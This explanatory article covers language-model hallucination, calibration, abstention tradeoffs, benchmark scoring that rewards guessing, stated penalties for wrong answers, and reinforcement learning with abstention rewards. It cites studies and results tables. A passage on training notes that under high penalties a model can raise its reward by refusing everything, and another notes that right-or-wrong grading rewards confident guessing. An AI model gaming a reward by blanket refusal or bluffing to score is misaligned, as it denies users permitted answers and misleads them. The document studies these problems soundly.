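A developer can also correct the confidence scores afterwards by using held-out questions to fit a simple function, such as one that turns 95 percent into 85 percent. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) did this for several post-trained models. Before the correction, GPT-4o mini assigned a confidence of exactly 100 percent to 45.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Afterwards, the average calibration error was below 5 percent on most benchmarks, but 7.4 percent on a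 medical one. *DiCal* (2026) also recalibrates post-trained models without changing their parameters, but warns that users may then put too much trust in answers that can still be wrong.

Post-training doesn't erase the information in a model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence and then let it abstain from answering. In 1,000 trials, it abstained more often when its confidence was low, even without instructions about when to abstain. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as alternatives such as the question's difficulty.

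### Abstaining with calibrated confidence

Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 birthday questions and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200. Its confidence is calibrated, since it is sure of the 800 and gives any guess about the others a 0.3 percent chance of being right. If it samples an answer to every question, it states about 199 false dates. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50 percent, it gives 800 correct dates and says "I don't know" 200 times.

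This doesn't contradict the theorems showing that calibrated base models must state falsehoods, because those theorems concern generative calibration. The system that abstains lacks that property because it never states the birthdays it doesn't know, whereas people sometimes write them down.

Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that avoids it is a program that combines a database of answers with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. They repeat the point in OpenAI's summary of the work, writing that models can abstain when uncertain. They are right that hallucination can be avoided, but the birthday example makes this look easy because the model's confidence perfectly separates known dates from unknown ones.

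### Calibration is not discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Three perfectly calibrated models might each get 750 of 1,000 questions right, yet benefit very differently from abstaining. In the table, the second and third models answer only the questions in their high-confidence group.

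| Confidence | AUROC | Answers given | Share of those that are wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 0.50 | 1,000 | 25% | 0 |
| 90% on 500, 60% on 500 | 0.70 | 500 | 10% | 300 of 750 |
| 99% on 700, 19% on 300 | 0.95 | 700 | 1% | 57 of 750 |

The first model gives every answer the same score, so it can only answer everything or nothing. Recalibration wouldn't help, because equal scores would still be equal after the correction.

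In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias estimated, for a more realistic case, how many right answers a model loses when it withholds answers to reduce errors. They simulated data to match a well-calibrated model from the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, with an error rate of 25 percent and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5 percent, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28 percent, and it would fall below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

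Published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method that measures the spread of meanings among sampled answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models lack the information needed to do much better. They cite classifiers that predict truthfulness from a model's internal activity but fail on new kinds of statements, and training that gets models to confess to intentional safety violations but not to hallucinations. This is reasonable evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit. The AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. A model asked only about national capitals and what strangers ate for lunch could separate its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, whereas the benchmarks they emphasize consist of obscure facts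 that models may or may not have learned.

They propose that a model hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them, using wording that reflects how likely it is to give the same answer again. The second model in the table above could state its 500 high-confidence answers plainly and mark the other 500 as guesses. Users would then keep all 750 right answers, and 200 of the 250 wrong ones would come with a warning.

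This keeps more information, but it succeeds partly by definition, because Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. The remaining 50 errors would look like facts, and users would have to check 500 guesses themselves. Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding an answer can be better when users tend to ignore warnings. The choice depends on how the answer will be used. A researcher looking for leads can use a guess that is right 60 percent of the time, but a program that fills in medical records probably shouldn't use one.

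### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

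Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show that accuracy can be misleading. They first asked the questions as written, then told the models that only correct answers would get credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
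| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On ordinary questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. In the last row, where GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions but got only 5.8 points more of them right. About 9 percent of the extra answers were therefore correct, compared with 43 percent of the answers it gave without the instruction. Abstaining removed about a quarter of the right answers it could have given and nearly three quarters of the wrong ones.

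### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 75 percent, which would actually set the threshold at 67 percent. The version in *Nature* uses 3.)

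Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams and classifier research. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with a penalty of 1. Their main addition is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the benchmarks developers already compete on. Otherwise, a model's score depends partly on whether its caution happens to match the grader's. With a stated penalty, one model can do well at every threshold. They call this *behavioral calibration*, and one can test it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

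In February 2026, they tested four models that have since been superseded on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the answers consistent. Their published scores imply these percentages for questions with no stated penalty:

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
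| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but it lowered accuracy for all four, which gives a developer judged on accuracy a reason not to use it. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, it removed about 14 percent of the right answers. Treated as a yes-or-no confidence score, the check has an AUROC of roughly 0.77 for those two models, 0.71 for Grok 4 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on a third of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found, Grok 4 is near its low end and Claude Opus 4.5 is below it, so newer models still lost right answers when they abstained to avoid wrong ones.

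Stating the penalty changed the models' behavior. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

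With stated penalties, the check improved every model's score at every threshold, including zero. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open scoring encourages developers to reduce hallucinations. At a threshold of zero, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the improvement there shows the benefit of a second attempt rather than of abstention. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so even a model that follows one well may still have to judge how serious a mistake would be.

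### Training with penalties

The same scoring can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods. TruthRL uses $\lambda=1$, which sets the threshold at 50 percent. Reinforced Hesitation, introduced in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), trains a separate model for each penalty.

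A fixed penalty gives each model only one level of caution, so a developer who wants thresholds of 50 and 90 percent has to train two models. High penalties could also make training unstable. If a model is right 20 percent of the time on hard questions and $\lambda=9$, answering one has an expected reward of −7. The model can quickly raise its reward by refusing everything, but it may then stop producing the answers it needs to learn which questions it can handle.

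Another approach, called RLCR, trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer and leaves the threshold to whoever uses it. Its reward includes a term based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average of this difference is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

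which is lowest at $c=p$. Stating a confidence of 100 percent for an answer that is right 70 percent of the time costs 0.30 on average, compared with 0.21 for stating 70 percent. Unlike a reward for correctness alone, this gives the model a reason to report its confidence honestly.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow different confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The method, RLEC, needs no separate filter or recalibration after training. It largely preserves the model's general abilities, and its calibration is competitive with that of other methods.

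Training a model to abstain should be compared with simply filtering its answers by a calibrated confidence score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) made this comparison with three training runs and two thresholds that were not used in training. With results from both thresholds combined, a separate learned selector answered more TriviaQA questions on average than the calibrated filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. The paper also tested a second question set, NQ-Open, but does not claim that its findings show reliable abstention across datasets. This caveat matters for any stated threshold, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence on one kind of question may be right far less often on another.
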